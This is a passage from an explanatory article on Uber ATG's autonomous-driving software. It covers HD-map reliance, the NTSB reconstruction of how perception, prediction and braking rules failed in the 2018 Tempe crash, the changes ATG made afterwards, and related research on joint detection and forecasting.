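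Being confined to mapped streets was less of a problem for Uber than it would be for a company selling cars to the public. Ranney pointed out that Uber could reserve its self-driving cars for trips they could handle. Human drivers could take the other trips while ATG gradually added streets.

Even with a correct map, a car that misjudges its position could drive into oncoming traffic, as *MP3* (Casas, Sadat and Urtasun, 2021) illustrates. The paper proposes driving without an HD map, either as a backup for such failures or as a cheaper way to expand to new areas.

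The MP3 system still needed an ordinary road map for directions such as "turn left", along with an approximate distance to the turn. From one second of lidar data, it estimated where the road and lanes were, which areas were occupied and how those areas would move over the next 5 seconds. It then took possible maneuvers from a library of human driving and chose the one with the best combination of safety, comfort and progress. The researchers assumed that a separate camera system would read the traffic lights.

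MP3 completed 74% of 164 difficult 18-second simulated scenarios without colliding, leaving the road or its route, or entering oncoming traffic. The best of the five other methods completed 23%. MP3 still made one of these errors every 218 meters on average, far too often for a real street. The comparison apparently did not include a car with an HD map, so it does not show how much performance MP3 lost by driving without one. MP3 also depended on HD maps indirectly, because the researchers used them to produce the correct routes for its training.

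Aurora, which bought ATG, continued to work with HD maps, and its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2022) has a section on HD mapping and localization. Research on using maps for detection also continues. For example, *Scene Reconstruction as Mapping Priors for 3D Detection* (2026) cites several methods for constructing HD maps from live sensor data. This research is not evidence of how much today's commercial fleets depend on prepared maps.

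## How the software classified objects and predicted their movement

The HD map recorded a street's permanent features, while the perception and prediction software had to handle everything that moved. The investigation of the Tempe crash made public how that software worked in March 2018. ATG gave the NTSB the system's records and played back the sensor data for investigators. The agency could check the recorded speeds against Volvo's data modules, but it depended on ATG for the classifications and the rules behind them.

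### From detection to a predicted path

The perception software combined lidar, radar and camera data into a single list of objects, prioritizing some sensors over others and recent detections over older ones. It tracked each object over time, calculated its speed and heading, and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. Ranney described perception as mostly learned models, which ATG trained on recordings where people had drawn boxes around the objects.

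The software then gave the object a goal. A vehicle in a travel lane, for example, normally got the goal of following that lane. The software used the goal and the tracking history to generate several possible paths. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the planning program changed the car's speed or steering. According to Ranney, the prediction software ranked the paths and combined hand-written algorithms with learned models.

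The NTSB documented several rules that mattered in Tempe. They look like the hand-written kind, although the agency did not specify this.

- When an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its tracking history and predicted its path as if it were new.
- An object classified as "other" got no goal. The software assumed it was stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.
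- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk got no goal either. The software could still predict a path from the person's speed and direction, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

### The last 5.6 seconds

Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road from the median on the car's left. The car was in the right lane. The NTSB reconstructed what the software made of her:

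| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
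| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The radar estimated her speed at the first detection, but this probably helped little because she was walking almost at right angles to the direction in which radar measures speed. The cameras may not have helped much either, since she becomes visible in the recording from the self-driving system's forward camera only about 2 seconds before impact.

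At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian on the right. That plan would have suited a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. Three-tenths of a second later, the plan no longer worked, and the software identified an emergency for the first time. By then she was in the car's lane, so her current position was enough to identify the danger.

### What each reset erased

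Suppose that Herzberg walked at a steady 1.4 meters per second, a normal pace. Between the first lidar detection and the change to "vehicle" a second later, she moved 1.4 meters across the road. Two positions that far apart are enough for a simple forecast:

future position = current position + speed × time

The car was about 80 meters away 4.2 seconds before impact. Extending the pedestrian's path from her first detected position through her current one would have put her another 5.9 meters across the road when the car arrived, which is where it hit her. But the software discarded the first position and predicted that she would stay where she was.

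The software discarded more tracking history with each reset. When the classification changed to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact, the lidar had tracked the pedestrian for 3.6 meters. By 1.5 seconds before impact, it had tracked her for 5.2 meters, more than the width of a lane, and the software again began predicting her path without that history.

The resets explain only part of the failure. The software apparently kept classifying the pedestrian as a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, long enough for her to walk about 1.5 meters sideways, yet it predicted throughout that she would stay in the left lane. It seems to have given the goal of following the lane more weight than the movement it had recorded, so keeping the history would not have been enough unless the software also gave that history more weight.

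A correct prediction could have prevented the crash even if it had come quite late. ATG limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s² and limited jerk, the rate at which deceleration increases, to 5 m/s³. Because of the jerk limit, the brakes took 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum permitted force. Within these limits, the car could stop from 45 mph in about 42 meters. It was about 48 meters away 2.5 seconds before impact, which left roughly 0.3 seconds for the software and brakes to respond.

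### Whether the software could recognize a jaywalker

IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety* reported that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. The NTSB had suggested this when it wrote that the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

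The software could recognize a person in the middle of a block as a pedestrian, but it did not expect that person to cross. The NTSB wrote in its analysis that the system could detect and identify pedestrians but would not give them the goal of jaywalking. Ranney showed a scene in which the software tracked pedestrians weaving between cars. The rule for pedestrians away from crosswalks would also have been pointless if the software could never classify anyone there as a pedestrian. The press summary therefore goes too far. In Herzberg's case, the software also failed to recognize her as a pedestrian, possibly because of the bicycle she was pushing.

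ATG knew that people jaywalk. It trained its operators with motorized dummies that crossed the road, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

The news site The Information had published a different explanation in May 2018, in an account of Uber's internal findings. According to Meyer's (2018) summary in *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn’t Prevent the Deadly Arizona...*, the system had detected Herzberg, but the software determined that it "didn't need to react right away". A passage quoted in *Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system* explains that self-driving software has to ignore harmless objects such as a floating plastic bag, and that Uber executives believed theirs was set to ignore too much. Uber responded that it was cooperating with federal investigators, according to Fox Business' *Uber self-driving car accident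 caused by software flaw*.

The Information correctly reported that the car had detected Herzberg and failed to react. In the NTSB's timeline, the software kept tracking her but predicted that she would stand still or travel along the next lane. The agency did not report a badly set filter. Concern about false alarms affected the last 1.2 seconds through a separate feature called action suppression. The leaked account may be a mistaken description of that feature, or it may describe a setting that the NTSB left out.

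### Why the car did not brake

ATG's software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of braking or more than 5 m/s³ of jerk. When it detected one, it held back braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second. ATG told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The only alert to the operator came when the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, although IEEE Spectrum reported that there was one when the delay began.

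After the one-second delay, the software braked up to its limits if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded the alert and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe. This left little chance of automatic emergency braking, because preventing the collision already required harder braking than the limits allowed when the delay began. One second later the car was closer, so braking within the limits could work only if the hazard had moved or the software had revised its estimate of the danger.

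In Tempe, the delay began with the car about 22 meters from Herzberg at 43 mph, or 19.2 meters per second. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would not have stopped it in time, but the remaining speed would have been

√(19.2² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 7.8 meters per second

or about 17 mph. The car actually hit her at 39 mph, and a person is far more likely to survive the lower speed.

Brakes cannot reach full force instantly, and the jerk limit made ATG's slower still. The same calculation with a gradual buildup gives these results:

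| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| Immediately at 7 m/s² | about 17 mph |
| Building up at 20 m/s³, the limit after the crash | about 23 mph |
| Building up at 5 m/s³, the limit in March 2018 | about 35 mph |
| What happened | 39 mph |

Removing only the one-second delay would therefore have achieved little, because the jerk limit would have kept the braking weak until the car reached Herzberg. The car could also brake harder than the 7 m/s² limit allowed. Tempe police found that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. At that rate it would have stopped in about 20 meters, just short of her, but only if the brakes had reached full force immediately.

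ATG relied on the operator to handle emergencies, and the NTSB named the operator's distraction by a cell phone as the probable cause of the crash. The agency accepted that briefly delaying a planned maneuver could be reasonable in a system under development. But it objected that ATG combined this delay with a policy of not braking when a crash was unavoidable, and had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking.

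### What Volvo's emergency braking might have done

Volvo's system was off because its radar and braking conflicted with ATG's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. In 17 variations, the braking delayed the car long enough for her to walk out of its path. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

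Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. It also rated the system's pedestrian detection only up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when the braking would have begun. But the NTSB cited a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organization, at the speed of the crash. A standard 2017 XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it. Volvo's system would therefore probably have at least reduced the impact speed.

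### Changes after the crash

By the time ATG resumed road testing in December 2018, it had changed each of the rules that contributed to the failure. The software could now assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing in the middle of a block, and it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. ATG shortened the one-second delay in stages and then removed it. The car braked in an emergency even if braking could only reduce the impact, and ATG raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³.

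ATG reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms. This is only weak evidence that the delay had been unnecessary, because the cars were now limited to 25 mph. Stopping from that speed takes less than a third of the distance needed from 45 mph, so the software would have needed to brake hard less often.

The NTSB asked ATG how the changes would have affected the Tempe crash, so ATG ran the crash's sensor data through a September 2018 version of the software. ATG reported that this version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian about 88 meters away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. It started braking more than 4 seconds before impact, early enough to have prevented the crash.

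ATG ran this test itself, on a crash its engineers had been studying for months, so it does not show how well the software would have handled other jaywalkers. The new rules on goals and history cannot explain why the software now classified her as a pedestrian. That improvement probably came from better perception models or changes in how the software combined sensor data.

In a replayed recording, other road users repeat their original actions even when the car behaves differently, a known weakness that Ranney explained in his talk. This matters less than usual here because the main question was whether the software would detect Herzberg and brake before she had any reason to react.

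### ATG's research on joint detection and prediction

ATG's researchers were also working on a different design, in which a single neural network both detects objects and forecasts their movement. No public evidence shows that these networks ran on the test fleet. They are relevant to the crash because they addressed the way an early mistake spreads through a chain of separate programs.

In *Fast and Furious* (2018), Luo, Yang and Urtasun pointed out that later steps in such a chain cannot recover from errors at the beginning. Their network took in five consecutive lidar scans, corrected for the car's own movement so that stationary objects lined up and moving ones left a trail. It used this to estimate where each vehicle was and where it would be over the next second. When a new detection overlapped with an earlier forecast, the system treated them as the same vehicle and averaged their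 positions, which let it keep following a vehicle that was briefly hidden.

In this design, the network receives evidence of movement in its sensor data, so changing an object's label would not erase that evidence. But the network detected only vehicles, so the researchers did not test it on a case like Herzberg's.

Luo and colleagues used 546,658 lidar frames from several North American cities and tested the network in areas not in the training data. Its average precision was 83.1, compared with 78.4 for the best of three other fast detectors. With a single scan it scored 77.2, so most of its advantage came from using several scans. Its tracking accuracy was 80.9%, against 73.1% when a standard method linked the same detections afterward. The network performed all the tasks together in 30 milliseconds.

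A one-second forecast covers only 20 meters of travel for a car at 45 mph. *IntentNet* (Casas, Luo and Urtasun, 2021; first presented in 2018) extended the forecast to 3 seconds, doubled the number of lidar scans to ten, and added the HD map and the state of the traffic lights. The network also estimated the probability of eight driver actions, including keeping to the lane, turning, changing lanes and stopping, and used these probabilities to forecast the vehicle's path. It learned to infer the likely action from movement and the map together, whereas the test fleet's software assigned goals largely from an object's class and position.

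The researchers trained and tested the network on over a million frames. When it predicted vehicles' positions three seconds ahead, its average sideways error was 0.53 meters, compared with 0.69 meters for a version of the *Fast and Furious* network extended to predict that far ahead. The map was particularly important for recognizing intentions. Without it, the network's average F1 score, which penalizes both missed actions and false ones, fell from 71.1 to 53.4. Inferring intentions without the map also made detection slightly worse. The network again covered only vehicles, and the researchers planned to add pedestrians and bicyclists.

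Both networks forecast a single path for each vehicle, so they could not represent alternatives such as two drivers at an intersection where either might go first. The scene-consistent model that Casas and colleagues published in 2020 generated several complete futures for the whole scene:

Y = f(X, Z)

X is the information about each road user that the model gets from the lidar and the map. Z represents relevant factors missing from that information, such as drivers' intentions or the next change of a traffic light. The model draws a random Z from a distribution it has learned, and the function f converts X and Z into Y, a set of predicted paths for all road users over the next 5 seconds. All the paths in a set depend on the same Z, so when two drivers' paths conflict, one driver yields in the futures where the other goes.

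On ATG's driving data, 0.70% of the forecast paths collided with another path in the same future, compared with 2.67% for the best of nine other methods. On nuScenes, a public dataset, the figures were 1.91% and 4.56%. The benefit for driving was smaller. When a planning program used the forecasts, 2.64% of its plans led to a collision within 5 seconds, compared with 3.10% for the best alternative. Casas and colleagues noted that the planner did not explicitly use the consistency between the paths, which may explain the smaller benefit.

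Researchers disagreed about how much of the older chain of steps to keep. Liang (2020), in *PnPNet*, restored tracking as a distinct step inside a jointly trained network, arguing that an object's past is key to forecasting its movement. Zhang (2020), in *STINet*, applied joint detection and forecasting to pedestrians, arguing that a pedestrian's path depends on details of shape in the raw sensor data that a separate detection or tracking step may discard.
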